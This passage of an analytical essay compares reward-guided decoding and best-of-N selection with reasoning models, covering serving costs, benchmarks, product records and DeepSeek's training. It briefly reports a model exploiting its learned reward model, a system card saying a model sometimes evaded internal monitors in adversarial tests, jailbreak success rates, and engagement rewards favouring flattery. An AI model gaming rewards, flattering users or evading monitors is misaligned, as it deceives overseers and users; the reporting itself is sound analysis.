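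Synchronisation is harder to share. The generator can't start its next token until the reward model has scored the candidates for the current one, so a 500-token answer requires 500 waits. If the models are on different GPUs, each wait includes a data transfer, and one GPU may sit idle while the other works. Best-of-N waits for the reward model only once, after the answers are complete.

Requests in the same batch may also need different steering. One customer might want strong guidance towards harmlessness, another a different reward model, and a third no steering at all. In vLLM, the code that adjusts token scores receives one table of scores for the whole batch. vLLM's *custom logitsprocs* guide warns that the rows change order at every step. A request may also have several rows if the server is checking several drafted tokens at once. Steering code therefore has to track which rows belong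 to which customer.

### The same budget spent in different ways

The table compares five ways of producing a 500-token answer, assuming that each sequence grows by 50 tokens per second. The times exclude prompt processing and scoring. Cache use is the number of cached tokens, summed over all decoding steps, relative to a plain answer. The cache figures for the guided methods assume a reward model as large as the generator.

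| | Tokens generated | Reward evaluations | Decoding steps in sequence | Cache use over time | Wait before the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 500 | 0 | 500 | 1 | None |
| Guidance, 10 candidates per token | 500 | 5,000 | 500 | About 2 | None |
| Guidance, one reward pass per token | 500 | 500 | 500 | About 2 | None |
| Best-of-16 | 8,000 | 16 | 500 | 16 | 10 seconds |
| 7,500 reasoning tokens, then the answer | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 256 | 150 seconds |

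Best-of-16 generates as many tokens as the reasoning model but has lower latency, because its 16 samples run in parallel while the reasoning model must generate its chain sequentially. Sun and colleagues describe the latency of best-of-N as largely unaffected by the number of samples, as long as the samples fit on the available GPUs. This is somewhat optimistic. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) found in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* that going from 4 to 16 candidates per reasoning step raised the time per step from 0.83 to 1.82 seconds on a 14-billion-parameter model. But even if the 16 samples took three times as long as a plain answer, they would finish in 30 seconds, compared with 160 for the reasoning model.

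On a busy server, parallel samples also displace other users' requests. Best-of-16 takes 16 places in the batch for 500 steps and the reasoning model takes one place for 8,000 steps, so the two use the same total batch capacity. Best-of-16 again has the advantage in memory, because both methods reach a peak of about a gigabyte of cache but the reasoning model holds its growing cache for 16 times as many steps.

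In this example, the reasoning model takes much longer than best-of-N to start showing its answer. Delayed streaming is still a common objection to best-of-N, because the server can't show anything until it has scored the finished answers. The reasoning model can show its chain of thought or a summary while the user waits, which makes the wait easier to bear. Best-of-N could show its first words early by using the blockwise selection of Mudgal and colleagues.

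So serving cost can't explain why companies preferred reasoning, since it is the most demanding option in the table. Reasoning does have the advantage that its length can adapt to the question. A model may stop after 200 tokens on an easy question, whereas best-of-16 generates 16 answers unless extra software, such as AdaBoN, changes the number.

### Cheaper reward models

The third row of the table describes methods that researchers have already built. *GenARM* (2024) uses a reward model with the same architecture as a language model. Its reward for an answer is a sum of log-probabilities, one for each token:

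$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

One pass through this model scores every possible next token. The decoder then multiplies the two models' probabilities:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the decoder picks the second token 73% of the time.

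With a generator and a reward model of 7 billion parameters each, GenARM took 7.28 seconds to generate 128 tokens on one GPU. ARGS took 7.74 seconds, which again suggests that scoring ten candidates need not be slow. CARDS, which generates and rejects short segments of text, took 87.09 seconds. Transfer-Q, which generates a 20-token continuation for each candidate before scoring it, took 130.53 seconds. With GPT-4 as the judge, GenARM's answers beat a DPO model's in 48.0% of comparisons and lost in 45.1%.

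At this size, however, GenARM saved little. Its reward model and the DPO model started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained for one epoch on the same data, but GenARM has to run two models for every answer. The case for GenARM is better with a large generator. A 7-billion-parameter reward model guiding a 70-billion-parameter generator recovered more than 70% of DPO's gain from training the large model itself. The reward model adds about a tenth to the computation per token, whereas the reasoning chain in the table multiplies computation by 16.

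FaRMA, introduced in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, also scores all possible next tokens in one pass. The table shows its results on summaries.

| | Average reward | Minutes for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.98 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 |

A separate reward model scored the summaries, so FaRMA could not get high scores just by exploiting its own reward model. FaRMA removed most of the delay and matched the trained models on reward, but the trained models were still more than twice as fast. On dialogue, a FaRMA reward model half the size of the generator cut the time from 5 minutes to 3, but the average reward fell from 1.80 to 1.41. Without guidance, the average reward was 1.18.

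Work on this problem continued after reasoning models became common. *UniARM* (2026) deals with systems that balance several preferences. GenARM needs a separate reward model for each preference, so balancing helpfulness against harmlessness means running three models per token: the base model and two reward models. A later method, PARM, combines the preferences in one reward model. Rashid's doctoral thesis (2026), which covers FaRMA, treats the computation that reward-guided generation requires and the quality of token-level rewards as separate problems.

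### Cheaper selection and search

Sun and colleagues tried to make best-of-N practical for large N. In their tests, one H100 GPU could hold 120 complete answers at once, and each doubling of N doubled the number of GPUs needed to keep the same latency. They considered 4 to 128 samples practical, but wrote that matching the best training methods might take 1,000 to 60,000.

Their method, speculative rejection, relies on bad answers often scoring poorly early on. For a request about stealing from a bank account, one reply began by warning the user never to do this and another by describing how hackers usually start. The reward model scored the two openings 2.92 and −1.88, respectively, and the finished replies 8.19 and −0.50. Speculative rejection starts with far more answers than the GPU could hold at full length. When memory is nearly full, it scores the unfinished answers, drops the lowest-scoring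 share (half in the main quality test) and continues with the rest.

For one pairing of generator and reward model, best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to reach the reward that speculative rejection achieved on a single GPU. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and best-of-120 as the baseline, speculative rejection had an average win rate of 66.2% across three generators, compared with 62.9% for best-of-3,840. The advantage was small on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the win rates were 55.5% and 53.4%. Sun and colleagues explain that this model is already better aligned and writes shorter answers, which leaves fewer chances to reject them.

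These savings would probably be smaller in production. The baseline used a standard Hugging Face function, which is less efficient than a dedicated server. More importantly, the method uses GPU memory that would otherwise sit empty while the GPU works on one prompt. A server with continuous batching fills that memory with other users' requests, so giving a whole GPU to one answer could displace a hundred or more requests.

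Geuter and colleagues reduced the cost of selection by letting a small model do most of the writing. The small model drafts several versions of the next reasoning step, and a process reward model scores each one. The software then adjusts each score $r$ according to how likely the large model would have been to write the step:

$$\tilde r = r + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{large}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{small}}}$$

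It chooses a step at random, favouring high adjusted scores. If the chosen step scores below 0.5, the large model writes new candidates. The paper uses $\beta = 0.05$ (in the notation of the tilted distribution), so a step with a reward of 0.6 drops to about 0.25, below the threshold, if it is a thousand times less likely under the large model than under the small one. Some correct steps are rejected this way only because the large model would have worded them differently.

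The largest reduction in total latency was 28%, when a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model drafted for a 14-billion-parameter one, with four candidates per step. Multiplying the average number of steps by the time per step gives about 15 seconds per problem, compared with 21 when the large model wrote all the candidates. Both figures include step-by-step selection, so the 28% doesn't show that guidance was faster than plain generation. Each of the three models had its own GPU, and the reward model took a significant part of the running time. Geuter and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning, so the test measures how long selection takes on a model that isn't using reasoning tokens.

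More careful scoring takes longer. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a process reward model that writes an analysis of each step before judging it and can also look at the steps that follow. Those later steps already exist in best-of-8, but in guided search the software has to complete each of the eight candidates before it can judge the current step. The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter version on a server with eight GPUs.

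| | Seconds per problem | Tokens read and written per problem | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, without later steps | 15.5 | 140,442 | 47.8 |
| Best-of-8, with later steps | 18.7 | 162,755 | 50.0 |
| Guided search, without later steps | 17.7 | 152,327 | 48.6 |
| Guided search, with later steps | 25.2 | 261,532 | 55.0 |

Looking ahead raised the latency of guided search by 42% and its accuracy by 6.4 points. The comparison includes no timing for a plain answer, so the full delay is unknown. A single answer from the same generator was right 41.0% of the time, and a majority vote over eight answers, which needs no reward model, was right 48.0% of the time. Compared with that vote, using the reward model raised accuracy by two points in best-of-8 and by seven in the best guided search. Many of the 261,532 tokens used for one problem are input, which a server processes faster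 than output, but the total is still very large.

Sampling reasoning models repeatedly can also take a lot of compute. *BatchGen* (2026) tested a method in which DeepSeek-R1 writes several answers, then reads some of them and writes improved ones, with 8,000 tokens per answer in each round. Batches ran on 16 GPUs with deadlines of 30 and 60 minutes. *BatchGen* recommends its system for services that can accept delays of minutes to hours, which rules out ordinary chat.

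### Which controls the serving software kept

vLLM's best_of option generated several samples on the server and returned the most probable one. The *v1 user guide* lists the option as deprecated "due to limited usage" and does not give cost as a reason. This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because best_of ranked samples by the model's own probabilities. Users can still request several samples and rank them with separate software.

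An earlier version of vLLM let each request supply its own function for changing token scores, which a customer would need for personalised reward-guided decoding. The newer version deprecated this in favour of functions that the operator loads at startup and that act on the whole batch. According to NVIDIA's *logits processing* guide for vLLM, a request can't supply a live function but can pass settings to one that the operator has loaded. A wrapper in vLLM also lets operators reuse functions written for single requests. SGLang, another open-source server, does accept a custom function with a request if the operator enables it, according to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* guide for that server.

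So reward-guided decoding is still possible on these servers, but mostly for their operators. The guides describe the new design without giving reasons for it, but efficiency and security are plausible ones, since one customer's code could slow down or disrupt a batch that serves many others.

Commercial APIs offer customers less control. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, its API fixed the temperature and the number of samples per request at 1. It also didn't return token probabilities, which a customer would need to combine the model with a reward model token by token. Best-of-N remained possible, because a customer could send the same request 16 times and score the answers. The API didn't support streaming for o1-preview at first, which is further evidence that streaming didn't determine which methods production systems adopted.

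Production servers do use some token-level control. Many let a customer require output in a fixed format, such as JSON, and block any token that would break it. This doesn't need a second large model, because a program can check the format's grammar rules exactly. For reasoning models, vLLM leaves the chain of thought unconstrained and applies the format only to the answer. A reward model could also be applied only to the answer. In the example above, it would then need 500 passes instead of 8,000, but it would have no influence on the reasoning that led to the answer.

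### Prices, reward quality and the trained alternative

Pricing doesn't seem to have been a decisive obstacle for selection methods such as best-of-16. Providers already charge by the token, so OpenAI billed o1's hidden reasoning as output tokens, which made reasoning easy to sell. But a provider could bill the fifteen discarded answers in best-of-16 just as easily. Customers might object to paying for text they never see, but o1's customers already paid for hidden reasoning.

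The quality of reward models is a stronger explanation, especially for guidance at each token. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, cut both off after the same number of tokens, and checked whether ordinary reward models still scored the preferred answer higher. The models did so for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the difficulty is that a good answer can have an unremarkable opening. The reward models agreed with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 more than 65% of the time about which opening was better. But guided decoding requires predicting which opening will lead to the better answer, and a score that is only slightly better than guessing helps little with that.

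Their downstream results fit this explanation. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ARGS beat or tied unguided answers in 56.3% of comparisons, while best-of-16, which scores only finished answers, did so in 69.0%. Training the reward model on partial answers raised ARGS's rate by less than a percentage point, but it raised the rate of a method that selects among longer chunks of text from 68.0% to 74.3%.

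But poor scores for partial answers can't explain the absence of best-of-N, and GenARM shows that guidance can match DPO with a suitable reward model. The most likely reason is that reward-model loops mainly competed with RLHF and DPO, and only secondarily with reasoning. In the FaRMA comparison, the trained models got the same reward as the best guided method and answered as quickly as an unguided model. Training also takes less total computation than guidance after some thousands of queries when all users share the same preferences. A company can therefore use its reward model during training, with no extra computation per answer, and use its per-query computation for reasoning, which improves mathematics and code results beyond what preference training alone achieves. No company record cited here explicitly gives this explanation, but it fits the measurements better than latency, memory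 or streaming does.

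## Product records: where selection among several outputs did reach users

Some companies built selection among several outputs into their products, in at least one case for millions of users. The best-documented examples predate o1 and selected for conversational quality, safety or engagement. Most later examples come with expensive subscriptions and run several reasoning attempts in parallel on hard problems.

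### From LaMDA to the Gemini app

LaMDA was a family of Google dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model sampled 16 replies, and the software kept the one with the highest score, based on probability and length. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google then trained the model to score its own drafts. Crowdworkers labelled thousands of replies for whether they were sensible, specific, interesting and safe. If a user says "I love Eurovision", for example, the reply "Me too" is not specific, because it would fit many other conversations.

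The fine-tuned model predicted these labels for each new draft. The software dropped any draft whose predicted safety was below a threshold and ranked the others by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

A bland draft with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 3.0. A livelier one with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 3.7 and wins.

LaMDA didn't need a separate reward model, since the same weights generated and scored the drafts. The model had already processed each draft while generating it, so scoring took only a few more tokens. This puts LaMDA somewhere between best-of-N and self-critique, because the model scored its own drafts but a fixed rule chose among them.

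Fine-tuning improved both quality and safety, and crowdworkers rated 92.3% of the final system's replies as sensible. Selection's share of the improvement is unclear because Google also used the scorers to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000 and trained the generator on those. The comparison with the pretrained model combines both changes.

The paper describes a research system. Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* says the Bard chatbot was released on a lightweight version of LaMDA, but it is only an inference that Bard inherited the ranking step. There is direct evidence of ranking in the Gemini app, as Google later renamed Bard. *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, explains that the app drafts several versions of a response, checks each against safety policies, ranks the remaining ones by quality and shows the highest-scoring one.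 Users could open the other versions with a "Show Drafts" button, though Gizmodo found that they might not differ much from the first.

Google had also trained Gemini with RLHF, so at that time it used both a reward model in training and a quality ranking for each query. The overview doesn't give the number of drafts or any measured benefit. It also predates o1, so it doesn't show whether Gemini still ranks drafts. Google's help page *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* describes a button for requesting another response and arrows for switching between versions, so the user chooses between them.

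### Live tests at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested best-of-4 on the app's users. The generator was GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. In the main retention test, the reward model had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the generator's size.

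Chai trained the reward model on what users did, without asking them to compare answers. One version predicted whether the conversation would continue after a reply, another predicted whether the user would keep the reply or regenerate it, and a third predicted both together. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

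| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would normally still be active on day 30, a gain of 30.3% raises that to about 13%. The margin of error on the retention figures is about 4.5 points.

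The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Chai could see this only because it measured both outcomes on real users, which most academic studies of best-of-N can't do. The design also isolates the effect of selection, since the groups used the same generator.

Compared with four samples, eight lengthened conversations by 6.9% and sixteen by 13.6%, but each doubling also doubled the inference cost. When Chai added artificial delays, one second shortened conversations by 3.0% and two seconds by 6.1%. If that trend continued, sixteen samples would still be worthwhile with four extra seconds of delay, so latency alone would not have ruled out a larger pool in this product. Chai stayed with four as a compromise between quality, cost and latency.

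The paper is unfinished in places, with "X%" where some numbers should be, so the smaller results deserve caution. Engagement is also a questionable alignment goal, because people may return to a chatbot that flatters them, and a reward model trained on their return visits would favour flattery. Chai also trained reward models on users' star ratings, which are closer to a stated preference. These models lengthened conversations by at most 9.8%, although they were not trained to increase length. The ratings contained little information, because 84% of them were the maximum of four stars.

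*Let AI Entertain You* (2023) reports a similar use of best-of-N for subject lines. ChatGPT wrote one, three or five candidates, and a reward model trained on users' responses in earlier tests chose which to send to users in live experiments. In another version, the reward model chose between ChatGPT's line and one written by fixed rules. Best-of-N suits subject lines well because five of them take fewer tokens than a single paragraph.

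### A scoring model kept for benchmarks

After o1, developers also applied selection to models trained to reason, but mainly to find correct answers. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using the equivalent of 256 samples per question. A learned scoring model chose among the samples without seeing the right answer, and with enough samples it did better than a majority vote. Each sample could use up to 64,000 thinking tokens, so the limit per question was more than 16 million.

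Anthropic states in the same post that this kind of parallel computation was not available in the newly released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so customers could not use the system that produced the model's highest GPQA score.

R&D World lists two of the company's 2024 AIME scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, 61.3% and 80.0%, and *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* identifies the second as the score from the parallel mode. On the exam's 30 problems, that is about 18 correct answers against 24. So in mathematics, parallel attempts still improved substantially on a reasoning model's single chain, though they used far more computation.

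### Parallel attempts for subscribers

In December 2024, OpenAI began selling "o1 pro mode", a version of o1, as part of a $200 monthly plan. External expert testers found its answers more reliably accurate and comprehensive. *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* (2024) described the mode as using more compute to think harder. This could mean one longer chain of thought or several parallel ones, so any selection among outputs in o1 pro mode is an inference.

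OpenAI was more specific about later models. The GPT-5 system card describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. The 2026 GPT-5.5 system card likewise describes GPT-5.5 Pro as OpenAI's standard model with parallel computation added. OpenAI has therefore documented the parallel attempts, but not how they are turned into one answer. The method could be a reward model, a vote, or another call to the same model to read the attempts and write a new answer. Only the reward model would make this best-of-N in the academic sense.

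Google's equivalent, Deep Think, seems to do more than select among outputs. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Google as saying that the model generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before answering. The version Google released to subscribers in 2025 reached bronze-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in internal tests, while a stronger version took hours per problem. The subscription cost $250 a month, according to ETCentric's *Google Intros Deep Think Reasoning Model for AI Ultra Subs*. In December 2025, Google added the Gemini 3 version for the same subscribers, and eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra Users* (2025) says it is meant for mathematics, science and logic.

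Neither company presents these modes as a way to make answers safer or more agreeable. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's. It tests the Pro setting separately where the extra computation could materially change the risks or the necessary safeguards. If the Pro setting selected for safety, OpenAI would presumably measure and report the improvement.

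The newest products leave more of the selection to the user. On October 16, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-6 Pro feature that sends one request to several agents at once, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users*. Each agent works on the whole request, and the user can inspect their results. This resembles Gemini's old "Show Drafts" button, except that each draft may now be a finished piece of work.

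Developers can also pay for parallel work by the token. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the marketplace OpenRouter lists a Pro variant at the same rates. At those prices, an answer that takes 10,000 output tokens costs 40 cents, and eight independent attempts cost $3.20 before any charge for scoring.

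### Classifiers that block

Many products also run a second model to detect and block harmful outputs. This is external selection in a broad sense, but the classifier receives only one answer, so it can't replace a bad answer with a better one. It also doesn't measure which of two harmless answers people would prefer.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers to some request are unsafe, and a classifier catches 90% of the unsafe ones without ever flagging a safe one. With one sample per query, the user gets no answer 9% of the time and an unsafe answer 1% of the time. If the model instead writes four independent drafts and the software shows the first one that passes the same classifier, the user almost always gets an answer, and it is still unsafe about 1% of the time. LaMDA and the Gemini app also ranked the drafts that passed.

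OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes production classifiers that make it harder to obtain harmful help, and a separate system that monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever the released model uses tools. OpenAI accepts a "significant compute cost" for this monitoring. The monitoring system doesn't choose among alternative actions. It is based on an internal one that alerts people who can stop the work, and in adversarial tests the model could sometimes evade the internal monitors.

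So a large developer runs additional models at inference time when it considers the risk serious enough, which makes it harder to explain the scarcity of reward-guided products by cost alone. For the behaviour of the model itself, OpenAI calls alignment the primary lever and monitoring an additional layer. It attributes Astra's better alignment to changes in training, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested Astra on harmful requests and over-refusal without the production safeguards, and Astra did better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

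### How far reasoning replaced selection

| System | What the selector scored | Evidence that users got it | What the developer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Safety, then conversational quality | Inferred, through Bard | Quality and safety, combined with the effect of fine-tuning |
| Gemini app, 2024 | Safety, then quality | Documented | No published figure for the ranking |
| Chai | Engagement | Documented | Conversation length and retention in live tests |
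| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a scoring model | Correctness | Documented as unavailable | GPQA accuracy |
| ChatGPT's Pro models | Probably correctness | Parallel attempts documented, selector inferred | Accuracy and completeness for o1 pro mode, as judged by outside experts |
| Deep Think | Probably correctness | Parallel ideas documented, with revision and combination | Olympiad performance |

Best-of-N reached production, contrary to the claim that these methods never did. The claim may be true of token-by-token guidance by a reward model, since none of these product records describes it. Reasoning models have not replaced parallel attempts in practice. OpenAI and Google sell both together, for about $200 to $250 a month, to people whose problems are hard enough to justify the extra computation.

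The evidence that selecting outputs by preference has been replaced is weaker than it might appear. The last clear record of a major chat product ranking drafts for general quality is from July 2024, and companies seldom publish enough about their serving systems to show that the practice has stopped. The 2026 documents show that OpenAI relies on training, reasoning, classifiers and monitoring for safety, and sells parallel computation for difficult work.

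## Precursor or dead end: developers' accounts and the later academic work

Inference-time alignment may have been a precursor of reasoning models, with developers moving its sampling, scoring and self-checking into training. Or it may have been a dead end, with developers trying its methods, getting better results from reinforcement learning, and leaving academics to refine techniques that developers no longer needed for their leading models. The best evidence for either account is a developer's own statement that it used a method, or tried it and gave it up. Resemblance is much weaker evidence, because two groups can have the same idea independently.

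### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search among its failed attempts. DeepSeek gives three reasons for dropping process reward models. First, general reasoning does not divide into clear steps. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and people cannot label enough steps by hand. Third, a model trained with a learned reward model comes to exploit it, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model.

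Reasoning steps are difficult to label. Suppose a model tries $x = 3$, finds that it fails, and concludes that $x$ must be even. The attempt ruled out a case but did not lead to the answer, so two careful people could label it differently.

Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used, builds a tree of partial solutions and explores mainly the branches that look most promising. In DeepSeek's version, the model marked its reasoning steps with tags, and a pre-trained value model guided the search for answers to a set of questions. DeepSeek then trained both models on the results and repeated the process, hoping each round would improve the next.

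Text has far more branches than a board game. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 43,000 sequences of three moves, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{15}$ sequences of three tokens. DeepSeek therefore limited the number of extensions at each point, but this could trap the search among mediocre solutions. If a useful next step appears in one in 50 samples, a search limited to eight samples misses it 85% of the time. The value model was also hard to train well enough for the loop to keep improving.

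DeepSeek explains part of this difficulty in discussing its choice of training algorithm. The longer a chain of thought gets, the more likely the model is to revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so an unfinished chain is a poor guide to the final reward. The same problem affects any decoder that scores partial text, because abandoning a chain over a mistake also loses the correction that might have followed.

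DeepSeek's attempts to train its model with process reward models and tree search failed, but it says this does not prove that the methods cannot produce good reasoning models. It found process reward models good at re-ranking finished answers and useful in guided search, but their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation. It also accepts that tree search can improve answers at inference time with a pre-trained value model. It published no scores for either attempt.

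DeepSeek compared long reasoning with repeated sampling using different models, which weakens its case against sampling. On a set of 2024 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 output tokens. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used a similar number of tokens to DeepSeek-R1, about 11,400, but improved GPT-4o's result only slightly. Voting with DeepSeek's own non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3, would have been a better test, because it scored 39.2% on the 2024 AIME, against 9.3% for GPT-4o. Voting also raised DeepSeek-R1's score on the same exam from 79.8% to 86.7%, and DeepSeek recommends it as a complement to long reasoning.

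### Selection as a source of training data

Best-of-N has a much better documented route into reasoning models. Partway through training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each of many problems and kept only the correct ones. It checked some answers with fixed rules. For others, it used DeepSeek-V3 as a reward model that compared the answer with a reference solution and wrote out its judgement. DeepSeek also removed chains that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, which DeepSeek used in the next stage of fine-tuning along with about 200,000 examples of general tasks such as writing and translation.

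This procedure is called rejection sampling. It samples and selects answers as best-of-N does, but uses the selected answers for training instead of showing them to a user. Meta had used it for Llama 2 in 2023, training the model on answers that a preference reward model picked as the best of several. OpenAI's deliberative alignment also uses a reward model to filter chains of thought before training.

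Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write rejection sampling and reinforcement learning in the same form. Both adjust the model along

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

and they differ in the weight $w$. In the earlier example, 4 of 16 attempts at a problem were correct. Rejection sampling gives those four a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. GRPO gives them about +1.7 and the twelve wrong attempts −0.6, so the model also learns from failure. A developer can therefore get from best-of-N to something close to DeepSeek's method by training on the winners, drawing new samples from the improved model, and giving wrong attempts a negative weight.

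Some evidence suggests a real connection, though it could be only a resemblance. Wang and colleagues credit the common formula to a 2024 paper by Shao and others, which also introduced GRPO. Zhihong Shao is a core contributor to DeepSeek-R1, so at least some of the people who built the model had already worked out how selecting answers relates to reinforcement learning.

Selecting answers during training also uses fewer tokens than selecting them for every query in a heavily used service. The reasoning examples that DeepSeek kept come to about 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek does not give the proportion it kept, but if it was one solution in four, it generated about 16 billion tokens. A service that ran best-of-4 on a million queries a day, with answers of the same length, would discard about 19 billion tokens every day.

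### Which stage improved the preference scores

DeepSeek published scores for each stage of training that show which stages improved reasoning (measured by the AIME) and which made the answers more agreeable (measured by AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard).

| | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, trained only on checkable problems | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
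| After fine-tuning a new copy on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning for reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After final reinforcement learning, including reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning for reasoning added 15 points on the AIME, but it had little effect on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly lowered the Arena-Hard score. The final training stage added less than 2 points on the AIME, but 25.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. R1-Zero, which had almost no alignment training, scored far below DeepSeek-V3 on AlpacaEval 2 (24.7 against 70.0), even though it was much better at mathematics.

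The table probably overstates how much the reward models improved alignment with people's actual preferences, because the final stage also introduced general instructions. In addition, DeepSeek created training pairs for the helpfulness reward model by having DeepSeek-V3 judge answers using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so the reward resembled one of the tests. Even so, the pattern counts against the idea that learned reasoning took over preference alignment by itself, since DeepSeek still used a reward model for that purpose during training.

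The safety results are even less favourable. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 risky questions, 25.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which starts from the same base model. When DeepSeek added jailbreak instructions, the figures rose to 85.9% and 36.4%. DeepSeek's service therefore has a separate risk control system, which flags conversations containing certain keywords and uses DeepSeek-V3 to determine whether to retract them. This system reduced DeepSeek-R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks to 4.3%, because 87.3% of the requests ended in a refusal. Most of the protection against jailbreaks still came from external checking, though it blocked answers instead of choosing better ones.

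### What OpenAI and Moonshot have said

OpenAI has disclosed less about its training. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, credits large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought and does not name any earlier method as its origin. But OpenAI obtained its best results by also selecting among many sampled answers. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one sample each, 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples.

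OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit, using public test cases, model-written tests, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, whereas submitting 50 candidates at random would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI was therefore using best-of-N with a learned scorer when it introduced o1, at least for benchmarks and competitions.

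The same announcement shows that reasoning does not always produce answers people prefer. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural language tasks. DeepSeek's scores show the same pattern.

Three of o1's researchers described its development in a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*. Lightman had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and his group had built several "bespoke systems" for it. He became convinced of the new method when a model trained with it outscored all of them. Lightman was also the lead author of the 2023 work on step-by-step verification that Wang and colleagues cite for process reward models, which score reasoning steps. In the podcast, he did not say whether the bespoke systems used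 such a scorer, or whether o1's training did.

Brown recalled that the team wanted a model to recognise its mistakes and try other approaches, and had long discussed how to do this. They then tried letting the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and the behaviour emerged almost by itself. Games partly inspired Brown. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and played noticeably worse without that time, but its tree search did not work for poker, which he had studied before. He valued o1's way of thinking because it applied to many kinds of problem.

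On this account, OpenAI wanted the benefits that self-critique and search were meant to provide, and got them without explicitly building in either. The account comes from people who were recalling their work while presenting a new product and could not discuss its details. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside analysis, similarly describes o1 as learning to search within its chain of thought without an explicit search algorithm, but it relies on what OpenAI had made public.

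Moonshot, another Chinese developer, trained its early reasoning model Kimi k1.5 without Monte Carlo tree search, value functions or process reward models, and presented the simplicity of its method as an advantage. This shows that a model could be competitive without those components, but it isn't evidence that Moonshot tested them and found them useless.

Some of the inference-time methods also came from companies. The 2020 and 2021 papers that recent academic work cites for best-of-N came from OpenAI, as did Lightman's work on verification, and Google researchers developed Controlled Decoding and BOND. So some of what looks like industry absorbing academic research is companies moving their own methods from one stage to another.

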